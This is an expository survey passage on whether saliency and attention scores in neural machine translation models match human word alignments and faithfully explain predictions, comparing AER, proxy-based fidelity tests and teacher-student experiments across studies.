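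Researchers noticed a flaw in AER before anyone used it on neural networks. Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, compare two alignments of a text with 100 sure links. Both predict 100 links. The first finds 50 sure links and gets the rest wrong. The second finds 25 sure links and 50 that are merely possible. Both have an AER of 50%, even though the first finds twice as many sure links. An aligner can also lower its AER by predicting only a few safe links, especially if the annotators marked many possible ones. In one French–English collection, they marked 4,376 sure links and 19,222 possible ones.

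Fraser and Marcu tested whether better alignments led to better translations in the statistical systems of the time. On a French–English task, AER explained only 16% of the variation in translation quality, and they recommended that people stop using it. Saliency methods are less able to benefit from AER's flaw, because they usually have to give every translated word one link, even when that link is uncertain.

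The one-link rule misses links when one target word translates several source words. When a model translates "the day after tomorrow" into German as "übermorgen", the rule links "übermorgen" to only one of the four English words. Researchers therefore often train a second model for the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, which usually lowers the AER.

### Attention comes before the word

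Bahdanau and colleagues presented attention weights as soft alignments from the start, which made the weights the obvious source of word alignments. But Ding and colleagues pointed out a conceptual problem with reading the weights this way.

Suppose a decoder is about to write the first word of a Spanish translation of "the green witch arrived". It could start with "llegó" ("arrived") or "la" ("the"). The decoder uses the same attention weights to compute the probabilities of both words, so the source word with the highest weight is the same whichever one it writes. If we align the output word to that source word, the alignment will be wrong for at least one of the two translations.

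A gradient doesn't have this problem because it is computed for a specific output. The probability of "llegó" has a different gradient from the probability of "la", so each word can get its own alignment link.

Despite this argument, attention may still align well in practice. If the model is nearly certain that "llegó" comes next, its attention weights may well suit that word. But this is not guaranteed, because training rewards the decoder for predicting the next word, not for finding translation equivalents, a distinction that *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) also draws. In some models, the attention weights are consistently off by one word. The same paper suggests that the relevant information has moved to a neighbouring position inside the encoder, in which case the decoder is attending to the right position.

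### Three architectures and three language pairs

Ding and colleagues tested saliency on an LSTM with attention, a convolutional translation network and a Transformer. They trained each architecture to translate in both directions between English and German (1.9 million sentence pairs), French (1.1 million) and Romanian (0.4 million). People had aligned the words in the test sentences by hand, with 508 sentences for German, 447 for French and 248 for Romanian.

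These human links raise a practical difficulty, because they belong to a human translation and the model would usually write something else. There are two ways around this:

- **Force decoding.** A program feeds the model the human translation one word at a time and computes the scores for each of its words, whatever the model would have written. The answer key is good, but the model may have to explain a word that it considered unlikely.
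- **Free decoding.** The model writes its own translation. No human links exist for it, so Ding and colleagues made an answer key with fast-align, a statistical program that learns from large numbers of translated sentences which words correspond. They ran it in both directions, treated the links that both runs found as sure, and treated the remaining links as possible.

The table gives the AER for German to English, in per cent. "Smoothed attention" averages attention weights over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with saliency scores.

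| Scores | Convolutional: force | Convolutional: free | LSTM: force | LSTM: free | Transformer: force | Transformer: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 27.4 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Smoothed attention | 40.2 | 29.4 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 55.8 | 51.4 |
| Gradient norm | 39.0 | 29.3 | 41.0 | 34.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 |
| Gradient norm with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 31.2 | 39.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 27.8 |
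| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 18.2 | 47.5 | 35.9 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 26.6 |

On the human translations, fast-align itself scored 28.4 and GIZA++, an older and slower statistical aligner, scored 21.0. Smoothed gradient × input on the convolutional network therefore slightly beat a program designed for alignment, even though nobody had trained the network to align anything. Merging the two directions gives a similar picture for all three language pairs under force decoding:

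| Source of links | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, smoothed gradient × input | 22.3 | 8.5 | 27.2 |
| LSTM, smoothed gradient × input | 23.7 | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| Transformer, smoothed gradient × input | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| fast-align | 27.0 | 10.5 | 32.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.4 | 5.9 | 27.9 |

The convolutional network beat fast-align on every pair. It also beat GIZA++ by a small margin on Romanian, the pair with the least training data. The Transformer did worse than fast-align on every pair. The French figures are low for all methods, perhaps partly because French annotators mark many possible links.

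Free decoding nearly always gave lower error rates than force decoding. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident about its own words, and that its translations are more literal than a person's and so easier to align. The answer key for free decoding may also be more lenient, because a link counts as possible if either run of fast-align found it, and the sure links are the easy ones that both runs found. So the drop in error rate from 27.3 to 13.7 on the convolutional network doesn't mean the explanations were twice as good.

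### What the gap between architectures shows

Plain gradient × input improved on attention only in the convolutional network, the architecture closest to an image classifier. It was somewhat worse than attention in the LSTM and did very poorly in the Transformer, with an AER of 77.7. Linking words that often occur in the same sentence pairs did better, with an AER of 53 in a separate German–English study described below.

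This could mean either that the Transformer had not learned which words correspond or that the gradients did not show what it had learned. Ding and colleagues list three possible sources of error (the model, the saliency method and the ambiguity of alignment itself) and say that they cannot separate them. But in their results, adding noise and averaging lowered the Transformer's AER from 77.7 to 36.4 without changing the model's weights, which strongly suggests that most of the errors at 77.7 came from the method.

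The Transformer's attention and layer normalisation are plausible causes, since they distort gradient × input as described earlier. Ding and colleagues did not test this, and their experiment came three years before Ali and colleagues proposed holding the attention weights and normalising factors constant. A useful experiment would measure how much of the 41-point drop doing so could achieve without noise.

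The gradient norm and gradient × input use the same gradients, but gradient × input also takes their dot product with the embedding. On the Transformer without smoothing, the norm did much better (51.1 against 77.7), so the dot product was making things worse. With smoothing, the two scores were equal. On the convolutional network, smoothed gradient × input beat the smoothed norm by 13 points.

Ding and colleagues attribute the norm's poor results to its lack of a sign. In one German sentence, the word "nur" ("only") has no counterpart in the English reference. Its norm score was high for several English words, including "should", but its gradient × input score for "should" was large and negative. People link a word only to source words that support it, so the negative score avoids a wrong link.

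That is a good reason to prefer gradient × input for making alignments, but less clearly a reason to prefer it as an explanation. If "nur" made "should" less likely, it influenced the prediction, and the norm correctly highlighted it. AER counts the highlight as an error whether or not "nur" had that influence.

### How much of the result is due to the noise?

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs seems to help gradients in particular. The smoothed attention weights were a control to check whether it improves any set of scores. In the convolutional network and the LSTM, smoothing never lowered attention's AER under force decoding. The control is less clean in the Transformer, where smoothing improved attention in several cases, by as much as 5.6 points from English to French. But it made attention worse in most others, and it never improved attention nearly as much as it improved the Transformer's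 gradients.

The amount of noise matters too. Ding and colleagues used 30 copies of each sentence and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, a level Smilkov and colleagues had recommended for images. In one sentence, the German "wir" had a very low score for its translation "we" without noise, but the highest score at 0.15. A level of 0.05 helped little, and at 0.3 the alignment was almost random.

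They interpret this to mean that the Transformer is highly nonlinear almost everywhere, so the gradient at any single point poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. If so, the smoothed score describes the model's average behaviour around the sentence better than its sensitivity at the sentence itself. A reader may want this from an explanation, but the explanation then depends on the choice of neighbourhood.

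The data came without a hand-aligned development set, so Ding and colleagues tuned the noise on 30 of the 508 German–English test sentences, using the Transformer, and left those sentences in the results. This probably did little harm, because the 30 sentences are only 6% of the test set, Ding and colleagues marked the affected figures, and the same settings lowered the error of gradient × input in the other architectures and languages without further tuning.

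I worry more that they chose the noise level by its agreement with human alignments, because this selects the version of the explanation that people would find most plausible. Someone who explains a model on a task without reference answers can't tune the noise this way, and has little reason to assume that 0.15 is still the right level.

### Alignment from deletion scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, extracted alignments from deletion scores instead, linking each translated word to the source word whose removal most lowered the translated word's probability.

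They compared two ways of removing a word. One replaced it with random words, sampled by frequency, and averaged the results. On Chinese–English, this gave an AER of 44.9 with one random word and 41.7 with 50. The other replaced the word's embedding with zeros and gave 41.8 in a single run. They suggest that zeros work well because of dropout, which sets random parts of the network's input to zero during training, so the model is already trained on some incomplete inputs.

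On German–English, deletion scored 42.8, compared with 54.0 for attention in the best layer and 26.6 for fast-align. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, got 38.1 for deletion with the same Transformer configuration as Ding and colleagues, close to the 36.4 for smoothed gradient × input. So deletion, which tests the model directly, agreed with human links slightly less well than averaged gradients did. Human alignments may be a poor measure of what the model used, but deletion also has flaws, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them explains the disagreement.

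In the deletion study's most revealing experiment, Li and colleagues had a Transformer translate 200 Chinese sentences, then aligned the translations with the source sentences by hand. This avoids the weaknesses of both force decoding and automatically generated reference alignments. They compared deletion with fast-align and with a small alignment model trained to predict fast-align's links from the Transformer's internal vectors.

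| Method | AER on human translations | AER on the model's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 41.8 | 20.4 |
| Trained alignment model | 38.9 | 29.8 |
| fast-align | 36.6 | 25.2 |

The two columns come from different texts, so only the rankings are comparable, and the rankings differ greatly. Deletion was the worst method on human translations and the best on the model's own. A method that measures the model's behaviour should do better on words the model chose, and this advantage did not show under force decoding.

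With force decoding, AER can also penalise a score that correctly identifies the source word the model relied on, if the model relied on the wrong one. The Transformer failed to predict 35% of the Chinese–English words that deletion linked correctly and 49% of those it linked incorrectly. On German–English, the figures were 24% and 36%. One explanation is that the model sometimes got the translation wrong because it relied on the wrong source word, in which case AER would count a faithful deletion score as an error. But some words may be hard both to translate and to align.

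Li and colleagues also applied deletion to the target prefix, the part of the translation already written. For about 70% of the translated words, the most influential word was in the source rather than the prefix. On German–English, deletion's AER was 33.9 for these words and 65.2 for the rest.

A Chinese sentence about the navigator Zheng He shows why the prefix matters. The English translation contains the article "a", which has no counterpart in Chinese. Deletion could only match it to a source word, and the result was the Chinese word for "navigator". When Li and colleagues included the prefix, the most influential word was "is", which makes much more sense. The second character of the navigator's name usually means "and", but the Transformer correctly translated it as a name, partly because it had just written "Zheng".

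### Where attention-based alignments go wrong

Ding and colleagues had compared saliency with a weak baseline, attention averaged over the heads of the Transformer's last layer. Saliency's large advantage over attention in Transformers mostly disappeared when Chen and colleagues used the second-to-last layer instead. On German to English, attention from that layer had an AER of 33.3, better than the 36.4 for smoothed gradient × input. With both translation directions merged, attention had AERs of 28.1 on German, 16.0 on French and 30.9 on Romanian, compared with 29.0, 15.3 and 32.7 for smoothed gradient × input.

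However, these baselines vary a lot between studies. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) uses the same language pair and a very similar model, but reports 47.7 for attention in the corresponding setting, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 over several training runs. The 14-point difference from Chen and colleagues' figure is larger than many of the improvements reported in this area, so small differences between studies probably mean little.

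Chen and colleagues then found a much better way to get alignments from attention. At each step the decoder receives the previous word as input and predicts the next. They read the weights for "llegó" one step later, when "llegó" was the input and the decoder was predicting "la", so the weights can depend on the word being aligned. With weights from the third of six layers, this lowered the AER to 20.9. Merging both directions lowered it to 17.9, close to the 17.8 that GIZA++ scored in their tests.

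The AER depended heavily on the layer, rising from 20.9 in the third to 55.7 in the fourth and 80.5 in the fifth. Lower layers mainly represent the latest input word, while higher layers increasingly represent the next output word. Chen and colleagues chose the layer without using human-labelled links, by picking the one where the models for the two translation directions agreed best.

This result shows that an ordinary Transformer contains good information about which words correspond, so its poor gradient results compared with other architectures were not simply due to a failure to learn alignment.

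The shifted weights show which source words the decoder attends to after it has received "llegó", so they played no part in choosing that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà make this objection and use the unshifted weights in their own analysis for that reason. Although the shifted weights had the lowest AER of any method that used only an ordinary Transformer, they don't explain the prediction.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also examined the alignment errors from the unshifted weights. In the best layer, 60.6% were links to the final punctuation mark or to the token that marks the end of the source sentence. Neither has much to do with the meaning of an ordinary word, so these links look like plain mistakes.

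The decoder multiplies each attention weight by a value vector from the encoder, and the vector for the end-of-sentence token had a length of almost zero. If this token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, it adds a vector of length 0.009, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. When the decoder attends mostly to the end token, it therefore takes in almost nothing from the source and relies on the target prefix instead. In one of five training runs, the model used the final punctuation mark this way.

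The kinds of words involved fit this account. Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often more than half of a word's attention went to the two final tokens. This happened for 49% of prepositions and similar words, 24% of nouns and 7% of numbers. In one of their examples, once the model has written "ladies and", it hardly needs the German text to continue with "gentlemen". It also has little need of the German to write the preposition "for" after "thanking".

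The supposed alignment errors may therefore be among the more faithful parts of the attention map, since they mark where the model was not using the source. Part of the evidence for this comes from smoothed gradient norms for the prefix, so that part can't serve as an independent check on saliency. The near-zero value vectors are more direct evidence because they come from the model's own computation.

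Later work tried to remove these links from the map:

| Scores from the fifth decoder layer | AER, German to English |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Weights times the length of the vectors | 41.4 |
| Weights with the two final tokens masked | 39.3 |
| Contribution to the layer's output | 38.8 |

The second row uses the method from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), which measures the size of each position's contribution. The last row comes from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), in which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues measure how close each position's contribution is to the layer's output vector. They also found that in almost every layer, the more attention the end token received, the more information came from the prefix.

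Masking the final tokens lowers the AER by forcing a link to an ordinary source word. For "gentlemen", this improves the alignment but arguably makes the saliency map a worse explanation, because it replaces a fairly accurate sign that the model ignored the source with a link that a person would approve of.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) also points out that the encoder mixes information from different words, which is another reason to be cautious about any word link inferred from attention. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that, in their German–English Transformer, only 41% of what goes into the encoder's final vector comes from the word at the same position. A saliency score at the embeddings at least refers to the word itself.

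### From good alignment to a faithful explanation

Ferrando's 2021 blog post *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)* described alignment as well suited to testing attribution methods, because it identifies the source words that matter for each translated word. This reasoning is convincing for some words. A model can't guess the surname "Burtone" from the prefix, so it must get the name from the source. If a saliency method gives the source name a low score, something is wrong with the method. Numbers and most technical terms are similar.

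The argument is much weaker for an overall error rate than for single words like these. GIZA++ had a lower AER than every saliency method on German to English without using the translation model. It would produce the same links for the LSTM, the Transformer or a human translator. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) lists newer neural aligners with an AER as low as 11.4. A low AER is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful to a translation model, because a program that does not use the model can achieve a lower AER than the saliency methods.

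Saliency scores are better evidence about the translation model than GIZA++ alignments because they are computed from the model itself. If they match human-annotated word alignments, the model must have learned something about which words correspond. But a model can contain this information without using it in the way the scores suggest, as Chen and colleagues' shifted attention weights show.

A model can also translate a word correctly by using words that no annotator would link to it. For example, the right French article depends on the noun that follows, so a faithful explanation of "la" might give that noun most of the credit. Li describes work by Ghader and Monz in which attention agreed with human alignments less for verbs than for nouns, yet the model translated verbs more accurately on average, apparently by making good use of other words in the sentence. A method that correctly credited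 those other words would get a higher AER than one that always credited the verb.

For words without a human link, AER can't distinguish a sensible attribution from a silly one. Whatever source word a method chooses for the "a" in "a world famous navigator", AER counts the link as wrong. AER also ignores the prefix, although about 30% of the words in Li and colleagues' study depended on it more than on the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used a form of LRP to measure how much models rely on each, and found that models trained on more data tend to rely more on the source. Two models could therefore have the same AER but differ a good deal in how much they use the source.

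Hallucinations are an extreme case. Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the prefix until their model wrote fluent translations that had little to do with the source, and found that the source's contribution dropped sharply. The usual procedure would still link every word of such a translation to some source word, because it picks the highest-scoring source word however low that score is. A word that scores barely above the others therefore gets the same link as one that determines the prediction.

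Ferrando and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation and a human-like alignment do not imply each other. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of human reference, links between words of the same grammatical type. Attribution maps from gradient norms overlapped more with these links than maps from value zeroing, a method that blanks out a word's value vector and measures the change. But the value zeroing maps were far more useful when the team built them into a new translation model.

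AER compares explanations with human judgement rather than with the model's predictions, as a fidelity test would. An AER of 77.7 is still evidence against plain gradient × input on a Transformer, since many of the misaligned words must have been ones the model could only have got from the source. A difference of a few points between two reasonable methods is very weak evidence about which is more faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods because it is too ambiguous, and recommend simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

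## Do saliency scores find the words a translation model relies on?

Changing a source word that has a high saliency score should damage the translation. Researchers can check this without human alignments. He, Tu and colleagues (2019) did so with Integrated Gradients in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*.

### Damaging the important words

He et al. estimated how much each source word mattered to the whole translation. They computed Integrated Gradients for one output word at a time, along a 300-step path from zero vectors to the real embeddings. They then added up each source word's scores over all the output words and applied a softmax, so that the importance values in a sentence sum to 1.

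In one example, a Transformer translated "It has always taken place." as "Elle a toujours eu lieu." The word "place" scored 0.42 for "eu" and 0.45 for "lieu", which makes sense because "eu lieu" means "taken place". "Always" had the highest importance in the sentence, at 0.22, and "it" had the lowest, at 0.12.

To test the scores, they changed one to five of the most important words in each sentence by deleting them, replacing their embeddings with zeros, or substituting other words of the same part of speech. They measured the damage with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

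When five words in each Chinese sentence were selected using Integrated Gradients and changed, the English translations scored more than 4 BLEU points lower than when the words were selected at random, and about 1 point lower than when they were selected using attention weights. Changing frequent words, or random nouns, verbs and adjectives, lowered scores only slightly more than changing any words at random. Integrated Gradients also did best on a recurrent model and on Transformers for five other translation directions.

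Replacing embeddings with zeros favors Integrated Gradients, because the method also uses zero vectors to represent absent words. But Integrated Gradients also performed best when words were deleted or replaced with other words, so this advantage can't explain the whole result.

Changing words chosen by saliency hurts translation more than changing random words, but the difference is not huge. Changing five words chosen by saliency lowered the Transformer's BLEU by 55%, or roughly 13 points on a system that scored about 24. Changing five random words probably caused most of the same drop. BLEU also compares the output with a human translation, so the test finds words that matter for translation quality. If a source word misled the model, removing it could raise BLEU even though the model relied on it.

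He and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients with a deletion score for the whole translation, computed by zeroing one word at a time and recording the drop in BLEU. As expected, the deletion score was better at choosing a single word to remove, since it measures exactly that, but Integrated Gradients was better at choosing two or more. Deleting words one at a time does not show how they interact, a problem that You and colleagues also found in classifiers.

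Their most convincing experiment used words that the model had failed to translate. Human annotators read 500 Chinese sentences with a Transformer's English translations and marked 553 under-translated words. These words should have had little influence on the output, so a good method should give them low scores. The table shows how well the lowest-scoring words matched the marked ones, measured by F1, which balances false alarms against missed words and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

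| Method | Lowest 5% of words | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Deletion | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

None of these detectors is accurate, but people can judge something about the model's behaviour here because they can see when the translation omits a word. The omitted word could still have influenced the rest of the translation.

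Some of the important words were not ones a person would choose. In English–Japanese translation, punctuation made up 9.6% of the source tokens but received 12.0% of the importance. He et al. suggest that punctuation helps the model divide a sentence into parts and reorder them for Japanese. In Chinese–English translation, words that correspond to two or more English words made up 8.7% of the source but received 14.6% of the importance. This higher share may be partly an artefact of summing scores over the output, since each of these words corresponds to more than one output word.

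### Can another model make the same choice from two words?

He et al. tested only one gradient method. Li, Liu et al. (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the gradient norm, gradient × input, attention and deletion by keeping the words each method ranked as important instead of removing them. Three of these researchers had also worked on the 2019 study that extracted alignments from deletion scores.

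Their fidelity test has four steps:

1. Run the translation model and record the word it considers most likely at each position.
2. Use an explanation method to pick the $k$ highest-scoring source words and the $k$ highest-scoring words of the target prefix.
3. Train a new network, the proxy, to predict the translation model's word from the picked words alone.
4. Measure how well the proxy predicts on new sentences.

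With $k = 1$, the proxy receives one word from the source and one from the prefix. To predict "verde", for example, it might receive "green" and "bruja". If those are the words the translation model relied on, the proxy should often predict the same word.

Formally, the score of an explanation method is

$$\min_Q\; -\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log Q\big(f(c) \mid W(c)\big)\big],$$

where $c$ is the full context (source and prefix), $f(c)$ is the translation model's word, $W(c)$ is the set of picked words, and $Q$ is the proxy. Nobody can search through every possible proxy, so Li and colleagues tried a feedforward network, a recurrent network and a self-attention network, and kept the best result.

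They report the score as perplexity, the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely words. These are the results for German–English with $k = 1$:

| Method | Transformer | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Gradient norm | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Attention | 13.8 | – |
| Gradient × input | 119.5 | 154.9 |

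Lower is better. The LSTM has no attention over the prefix, so attention could not supply a prefix word. The methods ranked in the same order with larger values of $k$, on Chinese–English and French–English, on larger datasets, and when the translation model worked from its own output instead of a human translation.

Li and colleagues also tested the selected words without a proxy, by blanking out all the other words and running the translation model again. The Transformer's perplexity was 54.3 with the words picked by deletion and 13,400 with those picked by gradient × input. The second figure is worse than guessing uniformly among the 8,876 words in its target vocabulary. The model had not been trained on such inputs, the same problem that Hooker and colleagues found with blanked-out images.

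The proxy avoids that problem but gives deletion and gradients an advantage over attention, because their scores depend on the word that the translation model chose and attention weights do not. If a method picks "green" instead of "witch", that choice gives the proxy information about which part of the source comes next, which the translation model had to work out. Li and colleagues did not measure the size of this advantage. The gradient norm and gradient × input both have it, so it can't explain the gap between them.

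The test may also favour methods that pick words in a regular way, since a proxy learns from combinations that recur. For the Transformer, deletion produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of source word, prefix word and predicted word. Gradient × input produced 2.62 million, of which 2.37 million occurred only once. Li and colleagues suggest that deletion's greater regularity may be one reason it did better. If the translation model has learned general rules, a faithful method should find them repeatedly, but a faithful explanation of an unusual choice might be hard for any proxy to learn from.

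They also report no result for words picked at random. A perplexity of 119.5 is much worse than 10.7, but without that comparison it is unclear whether gradient × input did better than chance.

### Do fidelity and alignment agree?

Li and colleagues computed both perplexity and AER for Transformers on three test sets with human alignments:

| Method | Chinese, small training set: perplexity | AER | Chinese, large: perplexity | AER | German, large: perplexity | AER |
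|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 10.8 | 50.6 | 7.7 | 32.7 | 5.4 | 34.1 |
| Gradient norm | 19.0 | 52.9 | 16.5 | 49.3 | 15.1 | 48.1 |
| Attention | 30.8 | 55.0 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 17.0 | 48.7 |
| Gradient × input | 180.9 | 79.2 | 263.5 | 79.2 | 197.4 | 73.5 |

The two tests rank the methods differently only on the large Chinese–English set, where attention had a better AER than the gradient norm but a worse perplexity. Li and colleagues say this is expected because the tests measure different things. But the fidelity test puts attention at a disadvantage, so the disagreement does not show that the norm is more faithful.

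The fidelity test also covers target words with no human link, since a proxy can still make predictions for them. These made up between 4.7% and 9.2% of the words in these sets. In one English translation, for example, airfields were crowded "as a result of" flight delays, but nothing in the Chinese sentence corresponds to those four words.

Gradient × input came last on every set under both measures, by a wide margin. The two tests have different weaknesses, so those weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

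### Teaching a student with attribution maps

Nourbakhsh and colleagues reasoned that if an attribution map captures how a teacher model connects the source and its translation, a student model given the map should translate better.

They used two teachers, Marian-MT (74 million parameters) and mBART (610 million). The student had the same architecture as Marian-MT and was trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, they computed a map with one score for every combination of source word and target word. They rescaled each map so that the scores for every target word ran from 0 to 1, then combined it with the student's matching attention scores by adding, averaging, multiplying or replacing. Multiplying usually worked best.

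The table gives the change in BLEU for German–English translation with Marian-MT as the teacher. The map was multiplied into the encoder's self-attention in the first two columns and into the cross-attention in the last.

| Map | Human translations, encoder | Teacher's translations, encoder | Human translations, cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0 | +20.9 | −0.2 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +19.6 | −1.1 |
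| Gradient × activation, top of encoder | +11.8 | +15.5 | +2.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.6 | +12.8 | +2.6 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +11.8 | +0.5 |
| Gradient norm | +8.0 | +12.0 | +0.3 |
| Gradient × input | +7.9 | +11.9 | +0.3 |
| GradientSHAP | +3.3 | +5.1 | −4.1 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between noisy copies of the input and random baselines. Without a map, the student scored 25.8 BLEU against the human translations and 54.6 against the teacher's. As a check, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also gave the student random maps, which lowered BLEU by 2.8 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which lowered it by 4.2. The gains therefore depend on what the maps contain.

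But a gain of 20 BLEU points is suspiciously large. The teacher computed each map using the finished translation, and the student received the map at test time as well as in training. A map shows roughly how long the translation is, in what order it uses the source words, and which source word matters for each target word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this is an oracle setting and use the BLEU scores only to compare methods. That comparison can still mislead, because one map may reveal more of the translation than another without being more faithful. In the extreme case, a map could encode the whole translation in its decimals, and a student that learned to decode it would score 100 BLEU.

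Using the teacher's own translations brings the experiment closer to a test of faithfulness, because the student must reproduce the teacher's output. But the map still comes from the finished translation, so the leak remains. The random control doesn't account for it, because a random map contains no information about the answer.

The large gains came from using the maps in the encoder's self-attention, which connects source words only to each other. This supports the same conclusion, because cross-attention seems the more natural place for a map of connections between source and target words. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the maps help in the encoder because it processes the whole sentence at once, which makes information about later words available from the start.

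When inserted into cross-attention, most maps barely helped the student or made it worse, and the two strongest methods lost their lead. Their main hypothesis, which they did not test, is that the student soon departs from the reference translation, so the scores for, say, the fifth reference word no longer fit the fifth word the student produces. If this is right, the poor results are not evidence against the maps. But because the ranking of methods changes with where the maps are inserted, it is weak evidence about which method describes the teacher best.

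Another of their experiments suggests that the test may favour maps that are easy for a Transformer to imitate. They trained a separate small Transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each kind of map from a sentence and its translation. For every target word, they checked how many of the map's top three source words were also in the Attributor's top three. Across the methods, this overlap correlated strongly with the student's BLEU, with coefficients between 0.88 and 0.97.

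The maps that the Attributor failed to reconstruct may have been noisy, in which case their low scores were justified. Alternatively, a student built from attention layers may benefit from any map that resembles attention, whether or not that map explains the teacher. The correlation covers only eight methods per language pair, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Results with mBART make it hard to conclude that attention is reliable in general. For almost every target word, mBART's attention gave the last source token the highest weight. Adding its attention maps to the student's attention lowered German–English BLEU by 1.1 points, although multiplying the student's attention by them raised it by 12.9. Multiplying by value zeroing scores raised BLEU by 25.3 points, and multiplying by gradient × input scores raised it by only 2.1.

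The comparison also varies the layer along with the method. Gradient × activation uses the same formula as gradient × input but applies it at the top of the encoder instead of at the embeddings, and that change alone added about 4 points with Marian-MT. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged the attention and value zeroing maps over all layers. Some of the gap between gradients and attention may therefore come from the choice of layers.

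### Gradient norm or gradient × input?

The gradient norm and gradient × input were practically tied in the student test but differed by more than a factor of ten in the fidelity test. They tied because Nourbakhsh and colleagues multiplied each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding, then took the Euclidean norm of the products instead of adding them up. Their version of gradient × input is therefore never negative, and positive and negative entries cannot cancel. In the toy example of "flights", the products 1.0 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, but their norm is 1.35.

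They also tried averaging the entries, which for gradient × input gives the usual signed score divided by the number of dimensions. The norm always worked better, though they give no figures.

A more serious conflict is with Ding and Koehn, who dropped the norm because it did much worse than gradient × input on language models. Their appendix shows that this depends on smoothing. One of their tests checks whether the highest-scoring noun that agrees with the predicted verb in number outscores the highest-scoring noun that doesn't. The table gives the share of newspaper sentences that passed:

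| Model | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | Gradient norm with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45.2% | 68.3% | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| Transformer | 55.1% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

Across all three of Ding and Koehn's architectures and four datasets, the norm did better than gradient × input in 8 of the 12 comparisons without smoothing, but gradient × input did better in all 12 with smoothing. Li and colleagues did not smooth, so their result agrees with most of Ding and Koehn's unsmoothed ones. The alignment experiments by Ding and colleagues are also consistent with this pattern, since smoothing removed the norm's lead on the Transformer and reversed it on the LSTM.

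None of these studies ran the fidelity test with smoothed gradients because, as Ding and Koehn explain, the test needs explanations for an entire training set. The German–English set has 167,000 sentence pairs. With about 20 words per translation and 30 noisy copies per word, SmoothGrad would require around 100 million backward passes before anyone could train a proxy.

Smoothing cannot be the only difference, because Poerner et al. and Arras et al. both found that gradient × input outperformed the gradient norm on LSTM classifiers without smoothing. Their networks chose between at most 20 classes, whereas a translation model chooses between thousands of words. The number of classes or the size of the networks might matter, but neither team tested these factors.

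Layer normalisation can't be the whole reason gradient × input fails, though it may well contribute on Transformers by making the scores nearly cancel. Gradient × input did even worse on Li and colleagues' recurrent model, and a standard LSTM has no layer normalisation. In Ding and Koehn's unsmoothed results, gradient × input beat the gradient norm on three of the four datasets for the Transformer and on none for the LSTM. If layer normalisation were the main problem, one would expect gradient × input to win more often on the LSTM.

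The tasks also differ in whether the sign matters. When a model predicts "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the singular "Europe" is evidence for "is". In Ding and Koehn's test, "Europe" should therefore get a large negative score, which the norm cannot produce. In the fidelity test, a word that counted against the prediction can still help the proxy recover it, so discarding the sign does little harm. Wrongly giving a useful word a large negative score does a lot of harm, because the word then goes to the bottom of the list.

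This suggests an explanation that none of the studies has tested. Suppose that a word's true gradient × input score is 0.1, but that the gradient at a single point adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 30 scores with independent errors raises this to 71%, because positive and negative errors cancel. A norm has no sign, so it would do better than gradient × input without smoothing, but averaging helps it less because its errors are never negative and so don't cancel.

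The explanation fits most of the language-model results but not all the alignment results, since smoothing improved the norm's AER on the Transformer by about 15 points. An easy test would be to rank words by the absolute value of gradient × input. If wrong signs are the problem, much of the gap to the norm should disappear even without smoothing.

Even where the norm does well, a high value does not necessarily mean that the model relied on a word. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, use the norm to measure uncertainty. They compute it for the probability of the whole translation and treat a large value as a warning that the model may have mistranslated the word.

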